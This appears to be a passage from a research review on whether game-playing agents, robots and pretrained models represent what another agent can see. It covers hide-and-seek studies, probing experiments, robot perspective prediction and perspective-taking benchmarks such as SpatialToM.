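*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) studied a cooperative game in which three agents had to each cover a different one of three landmarks without colliding. Each agent received 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The agents received no images and had no memory.

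After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more and used linear probes to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. They fitted a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps. Probes on the first hidden layer's activations were 50% to 70% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the second hidden layer and the raw observations were less accurate, and probes on the agent's own actions did no better than chance.

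The probes beat chance from the first time step, when the agents had barely moved. An agent that starts near a landmark will often end up there, so the probes may have detected distance more than intention. Although a weighted sum of coordinates can't compute a distance, a weighted sum of a nonlinear layer's outputs can approximate one, even if the layer's weights are random. Matiisen and colleagues did not report how well the probes did on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from training.

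They then paired one trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The table shows how often the three agents covered all the landmarks in one of the training runs.

| Landmark left free | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Three agents that had trained together succeeded in 48% of episodes. With scripted partners, a trained agent succeeded on average in 73% of episodes when the free landmark was its favourite and 14% otherwise. The agents had divided the landmarks among themselves during training. Agent 3, for instance, covered landmark 3 in 99% of the team's successful episodes. With a fixed division, an agent does not need to work out where the others are going, but the division stops working when a stranger takes the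 agent's usual landmark.

The probe results and the failures come from different networks, so they don't show that these agents knew their partners' goals but couldn't use that knowledge with strangers. In the agents that failed, a probe could score well just by predicting each partner's favourite landmark. The researchers therefore took their 50% to 70% figures from agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, so that none could rely on a particular partner's habits. Those agents did about as well with scripted partners as with trained ones. Training each agent with a changing set of partners improved its results with trained partners but didn't close the gap.

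A hider that trains against a fixed patrol can form similar habits, which the test with reordered waypoints would expose. A researcher could also freeze the hider and its probe and give the seeker a new body, to see whether the probe depends on the old body's appearance. A harder test would narrow the seeker's field of view from 120 degrees to 60. The images would look the same, but H would now be false whenever the seeker's heading was between 30 and 60 degrees away from the hider. A hider without memory couldn't detect the narrower view, so it would keep treating those positions as exposed.

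Some agents can cope with unfamiliar partners or opponents. The recurrent agents in Overcooked adapted to new partners, and the food-game agents with a built-in predictor kept an advantage against new foragers.

### New tasks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) took OpenAI agents that had learned hide-and-seek and trained them further on five new tasks. For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch and agents that had first learned to explore by earning a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely met.

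| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it in place and go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Blueprint construction | Move boxes to marked places | Slightly better than both comparisons |
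| Object counting | Remember how many boxes had gone out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | Slower to learn than the exploring agents |

The shelter construction result is the most surprising, since these agents had built shelters throughout the game. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were so entangled that the agents couldn't easily reuse just one of them in further training.

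Object counting is closest to the question of what a hider represents, because it tests memory for things out of view. It was also a probing experiment, in which the researchers froze the policy and trained a classifier to read the count from it. The ability faded after the first phase of the game, in which the agents mostly ran and chased. Information that a probe can read early in training may therefore be gone by the end, which is another reason to probe copies of a hider saved during training as well as the finished network.

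None of the five tasks required an agent to work out what another agent could see. Success on such a task would still not have shown that a representation of visibility had emerged from images and survival alone, because these agents received object states and their reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders.

### Physical robots

A hider in 2019 trained for 8 million steps, which would take weeks on a small physical robot that moves a few times a second. In their 2021 robot study, Chen and colleagues avoided this by training a network to generate an image of what the seeker would see, which required far less experience.

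Two 3D-printed robots, each about the size of a hand, moved around a 1.2-metre square with three obstacles. Both moved at 10 millimetres per step, so neither could travel more than a metre in a full trial of 100 steps (about 25 seconds). The seeker followed nearly the same script as in the 2019 game, but explored the room instead of patrolling fixed waypoints.

An overhead camera tracked markers on both robots, but each robot's observation was limited to what a forward-facing depth camera with an 86-degree field of view could see. The system turned this observation into a top-down map that always showed the robot's own position but showed the other robot only when it was in view. The network therefore never had to find a seeker in a first-person image.

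A hider moving at random lasted only 20 to 30 steps, too few to teach the network much about longer chases. So the researchers had a person play the hider 100 times, and the robot then replayed those movements from new starting positions. This produced 1,000 training trajectories, totaling at most 100,000 steps, and another 200 trajectories for validation and testing.

1. It took the hider's current map and a possible route, drawn as two images that showed how often the hider would visit each place and in what order.
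2. A network predicted the map that the seeker would have at a given moment in the future. In training, it learned to reduce the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between its prediction and the seeker's real map.
3. A second network used the predicted map to estimate whether the seeker would have caught the hider by then.
4. The system repeated these steps for 121 destinations, checking every tenth step of each route, and sent the hider to the safest one. If several were equally safe, it chose the farthest.

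The second network predicted capture with 88.39% accuracy on the physical robots. Chen and colleagues then built a simulated copy of the arena, retrained the system on 4,500 simulated trajectories, and compared it with three alternatives.

| What the system predicted before estimating capture | Accuracy in simulation |
|---|---|
| The seeker's future view | 88.45% |
| The seeker's future view, with the planned route given as numbers instead of images | 82.98% |
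| The hider's own future view | 76.61% |
| Nothing (it estimated capture directly) | 76.40% |

Predicting the seeker's view improved accuracy by almost 12 points over predicting the hider's own view. On 1,000 test examples, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Modelling a rival's view therefore helps, but this representation did not emerge on its own. The training label was the seeker's view, which showed the hider whenever the seeker could see it, so the label already included whether the hider was visible to the seeker.

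The researchers trained the physical system on recordings from the physical robots, so the close match between 88.39% and 88.45% is not evidence of transfer from simulation either.

Part of the benefit may come from predicting where the seeker will be rather than what it will see. The seeker's map always shows its own position, whereas the hider's map shows the seeker only when it is in sight. Capture depends on the distance between the robots, so the predicted position would be useful even if the rest of the predicted view were wrong. Comparing the results with those of a system that predicted only the seeker's position would separate the two effects. The paper doesn't report how often the seeker caught the hider, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing even 76% is.

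In simulation, the system picked the safer of two destinations 75.29% of the time when looking 200 steps ahead, the longest span in training, and 72.77% of the time at 350 steps. The longer span is 175% of the training maximum, or 75% beyond it, although the abstract describes this as extrapolating "by 175% beyond the training horizon". For the physical robots, the paper shows successful escapes but doesn't report how often the hider escaped. It leaves seekers that change their behaviour to future work.

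In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot seek a hider steered by one of the researchers. Both players were TurtleBot3s, small wheeled robots. The researcher used a game controller and saw only a map and the picture from the hider's front camera. The hider followed one of six strategies, each leading to a hiding place. The seeker knew all six but not which one the hider was using.

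After each sighting, the seeker updated its belief in each strategy g by the rule

new belief in g ∝ (probability of the observed move under g) × (old belief in g).

Ghose and colleagues programmed the seeker to drive the hider towards places where the hider's possible strategies call for different moves, since a move there helps the seeker tell which strategy the hider is using. Suppose two strategies are equally likely, and the hider turns left. If one strategy predicts a left turn with 90% probability and the other with 10%, the seeker's belief in the first rises from 50% to 90%. If both predict it with 80% probability, the belief stays at 50%. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee in the intended direction, then left the hider's view so that the hider would return to its original route.

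In 30 physical trials, the seeker using this method caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with about 66 when it explored at random and 51 when it simply approached the hider on sight. The trials favoured the method because the hider always used a strategy from the seeker's list.

This seeker more clearly acts on what its rival can see than any of the 2019 hiders did, but its designers built in that ability. They trained a detector on pictures of the robot to estimate the hider's position and heading, and the software calculated what the hider could see by tracing straight lines across a grid map. Chen and colleagues' robots instead learned from labels to predict the rival's view.

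None of the studies reviewed here trained a hider on simulated images and then ran it on a robot. Image-based policies can transfer from simulation to a robot in simpler tasks. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot arm that learned in simulation to reach for objects such as a rubber duck. It succeeded about 90% of the time, with no sign that the transfer to the real arm had reduced its performance. The developers found it essential to vary the simulated images during training. However, the arm had no opponent, so this result doesn't show whether a hider would still represent what a rival can see after the same transfer.

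### Real images

Photographs contain shadows, clutter and textures that a simple game arena lacks. The Cache features worked to some extent on photographs, but only in tests about scenes and surfaces. No study reviewed here fitted a probe for self-visibility to a network processing real footage. The 2021 robots don't fill this gap, because their network received maps instead of footage.

The nearest evidence comes from *The 3D-PC* (2024), which tested people and neural networks on images of natural scenes. Some tasks involved judging the depth order of objects, and others involved judging what is visible from another viewpoint. One version of the viewpoint task was designed to make visual shortcuts less effective. People were nearly perfect at perspective taking, while most of the networks were near chance. *The 3D-PC* concludes that current networks learn basic 3D properties well but reason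 about them poorly. Those networks learned from large image collections, not from playing against an opponent, so the results can't show what a hider would learn, but they do show that a network can judge depth well without being able to take another's perspective.

Researchers could test a hider with two robots carrying ordinary cameras. As the robots moved around a room, each frame from the hider's camera would get its label for H from the seeker's camera: H is true if the hider appears in the seeker's picture at that moment. The researchers would then run a frozen, simulation-trained hider on the footage and compare three probes:

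- the original probe, fitted to simulated frames
- a new probe, fitted to the hider's activations on real frames
- another new probe, fitted to an untrained network's activations on the same real frames

If the original probe still worked, the network would be encoding H in much the same way for both kinds of image. If only the new probe on the trained hider worked, the network would still be encoding H, but in a different form. The policy's later layers would probably not use it correctly, since they were trained on the old form. If the trained and untrained networks gave equal results, the hider's training would have contributed nothing that carried over to real images.

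### Pretrained models

Pretrained models learn from large amounts of text and images before they play their first game. *AgentGarten* describes a version of hide-and-seek in which one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, plays both roles. The hider arranges the scene first, for instance by moving panels, and then the seeker takes its turn. Each player receives first-person images but no coordinates, and acts by writing short Python programs. A neural network generates the images from the simulator's geometry. After each round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and writes down lessons for later rounds.

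The hiders built a shelter by round 4 and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, so these strategies took at most 20 and 50 games. OpenAI's 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes. The developers warn against treating this as a direct comparison of learning efficiency. OpenAI's agents started from random weights and had to learn how objects behave, while the pretrained model started with knowledge of what walls and ramps are for and had to learn to handle them in this simulator.

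The game also provides little evidence about H. The hider finishes before the seeker begins, so it has to anticipate a search but never has to notice that a moving opponent has spotted it. The developers described the strategies that appeared but did not probe what the model represented.

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of another agent's view more directly, using 1,172 questions of 14 types about two agents in a simulated home. A model receives images or video from one agent, the observer, and must say what the other agent can see, knows or will do. The correct answers come from the simulator's geometry and its record of events. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered in a single step.

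| Question type | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini4-Argon | GPT6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object can the other agent see? | 58.90 | 82.19 | 75.34 | 53.42 |
| Which picture shows the other agent's view? | 36.00 | 65.00 | 53.00 | 42.00 |
| Which places does the other agent think the observer knows to be empty? | 27.59 | 37.93 | 41.38 | 27.59 |
| Average of all 14 types | 36.57 | 64.95 | 61.77 | 47.17 |

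The first row is a level-1 task and the second is close to level 2. All four models did better on the first, as children do, though the two tasks may also differ in how easy their answers are to guess.

The third row comes closest to self-visibility, because the answer depends on whether the other agent has seen the observer. There were only about 29 such questions, and the best model got 12 right. GPT6-Astra repeatedly made the same mistake in five of the questions. The observer had watched, unnoticed, while the other agent checked some cabinets, but the model answered as if the other agent knew that the observer had learned what was inside. In the terms used for hiders, S was true and H was false, but the model answered as if H were also true.

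Much of the difficulty was in working out the scene from the videos. When Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with written records of every position and action, GPT6-Astra's accuracy on a sample of 280 questions rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. On the 20 questions of the type in the third row, it rose from 45% to 90%, and the repeated mistake disappeared. The records also included events the observer's camera had missed, so the improvement doesn't measure errors of vision alone.

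Models that correctly predicted what another agent would do did not always use the prediction in their own plans. In one pair of videos, two agents had to fetch objects from different cabinets without communicating. GPT6-Astra correctly predicted its partner's choice in each video, but it chose the same cabinet for itself both times, and in one video that was the cabinet its partner would choose. Juneja and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and action on a larger scale, where none of seven pretrained models completed any of the harder tasks in all three attempts.

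A pretrained model may have learned about visibility from human descriptions, since people often write about who can see whom, who is hiding and what a wall conceals. The 2019 hiders started from random weights, and most were rewarded only for survival, so if their networks encode H, the game must have produced that encoding. A pretrained model's score, even a perfect one, therefore can't show whether a game would teach a network about visibility.

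Pretrained networks could still help to test emergence if researchers changed the baseline. For a hider that starts with a pretrained image network and then learns to survive, the baseline would be the pretrained network before its first game, tested on the same frames, rather than a network with random weights. Any gain in probe accuracy for H would then come from the hide-and-seek training. If the pretrained network already scored 95%, that training could add at most five percentage points, and the experiment could not test whether survival alone produces the representation.
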